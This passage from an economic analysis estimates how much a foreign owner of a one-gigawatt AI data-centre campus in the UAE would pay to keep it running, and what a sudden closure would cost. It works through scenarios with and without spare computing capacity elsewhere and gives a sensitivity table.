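The country has other AI sites, but they don't close the gap. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* reports that Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, is installing 16,000 Nvidia chips. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the campus's developer is also due to deliver 100 megawatts in Ajman. The Emirates now intends to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites across the country, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

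Some argue that hosts have more leverage than this because computing power is scarce everywhere. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people "don't realize how scarce" it is. If every machine is busy, losing even a modest site leaves someone without computing power.

A shortage makes each site harder to replace. But if the owner lost a site, it would drop its least valuable work first, wherever that work was running, so it would lose less than the site's average earnings suggest. Leicht's threshold measures whether a host could move the world price, but a host that wants something from one company only needs to matter to that company.

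### A one-gigawatt campus with spare capacity elsewhere

The formula from the air-base example, V − A + K/T, gives the most the owner would pay each year to stay. These are the inputs for a hypothetical one-gigawatt campus, in billions of dollars:

- V, the yearly value of the campus, is 15. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of new chips earn nearly $200 million a month, or about 24 a year for a gigawatt. If rental prices fall by a quarter each year, the average over four years is 16.4. Power, staff and repairs take about 1.5 of that.
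- A, the yearly value of a substitute, is 14.5. In the Carnegie model an Emirati site is worth 3.5 percent more than an American one.
- K, the cost of moving, is 6. The owner moves when its chips are due for replacement, so it pays only for a new building with power and cooling.
- T, the years over which it spreads that cost, is 12, the operating life in the Carnegie model.

15 − 14.5 + 6/12 = 1.0

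V and A both leave out taxes and fees, so the owner would pay up to $1 billion a year more than another country would charge. The host earned $100 million a year from the earlier 100-megawatt site. At the same rate, a site ten times the size would bring in $1 billion a year, so the host could at most double that income. An increase of half that much, $500 million a year, is likelier if the two sides are equally patient.

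For a sudden closure, suppose that 90 percent of the work moves within a week and the rest waits three months for permission to leave the country. The average wait is about 15 days, which costs the owner about $0.6 billion:

15 × 15/365 = 0.6

This assumes that the spare machines belong to the owner. If the owner had to rent machines from a competitor at market prices, the rent would use up most of what its customers paid.

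### The same campus without spare capacity

Now suppose that companies are already using every site with power. The owner can build another campus, but it would have built and filled that one anyway, so leaving still costs it a whole campus. The best it can do is stop buying chips for the old one, which saves 6.25 a year. A is then 6.25, and there is no move to pay for:

15 − 6.25 = 8.75

The owner would now pay up to $8.75 billion a year for as long as the shortage lasts.

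After a sudden closure it would need about 24 months to get a new American site running. Capacity would then build up over the next twelve months, which costs about as much as another six months with nothing. That makes two and a half years:

15 × 2.5 = 37.5

This estimate is probably too high, because it treats all the delayed work as lost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt site a year late costs about $550 million, allowing for the money the chips still earn later. For a site ten times that size, a delay of two and a half years would cost about $14 billion. If the old chips were half worn out and the owner never got them back, that would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $26 billion.

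The table changes one assumption at a time, again in billions of dollars.

| | Most the owner would pay each year | Cost of a sudden closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Spare capacity elsewhere** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The substitute earns 10 percent less than the campus | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| The owner plans only four years ahead | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| The host keeps the chips, half worn out | 2.0 | 13 |
| **No spare capacity** | 8.75 | 37.5 |
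| The new site opens as fast as Abilene | 8.75 | 24 |
| The new site opens as slowly as in Germany | 8.75 | 60 |
| V is 22, because rental prices don't fall | 16 | 55 |
| V is 5, because chips rent for far less | 0 | 13 |

Spare capacity affects the estimate most. Without it, the owner would pay almost nine times as much to stay and lose about sixty times as much in a sudden closure. The chips' earnings matter second most. At the low figure for V, which comes from the lower rental price in the earlier 100-megawatt example, the owner would not bother to refill the campus, so the host could charge nothing extra. That is unlikely during a shortage, because scarce chips would rent for more.

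The host's bargaining power also depends on whether the owner is short of chips or electricity. An owner that has power at other sites but too few chips can put its next chips there, which leaves the host with little to offer. The host's power connection is worth billions if the owner has chips but nowhere to plug them in. In an interview quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described his company's problem as a lack of power.

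Supplying that power also has a cost for the host. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the full five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, so one gigawatt would take about a twentieth. A host with plenty of electricity can supply that gigawatt cheaply, but one that is short of electricity would have to charge more just to cover the cost to its own homes and factories.
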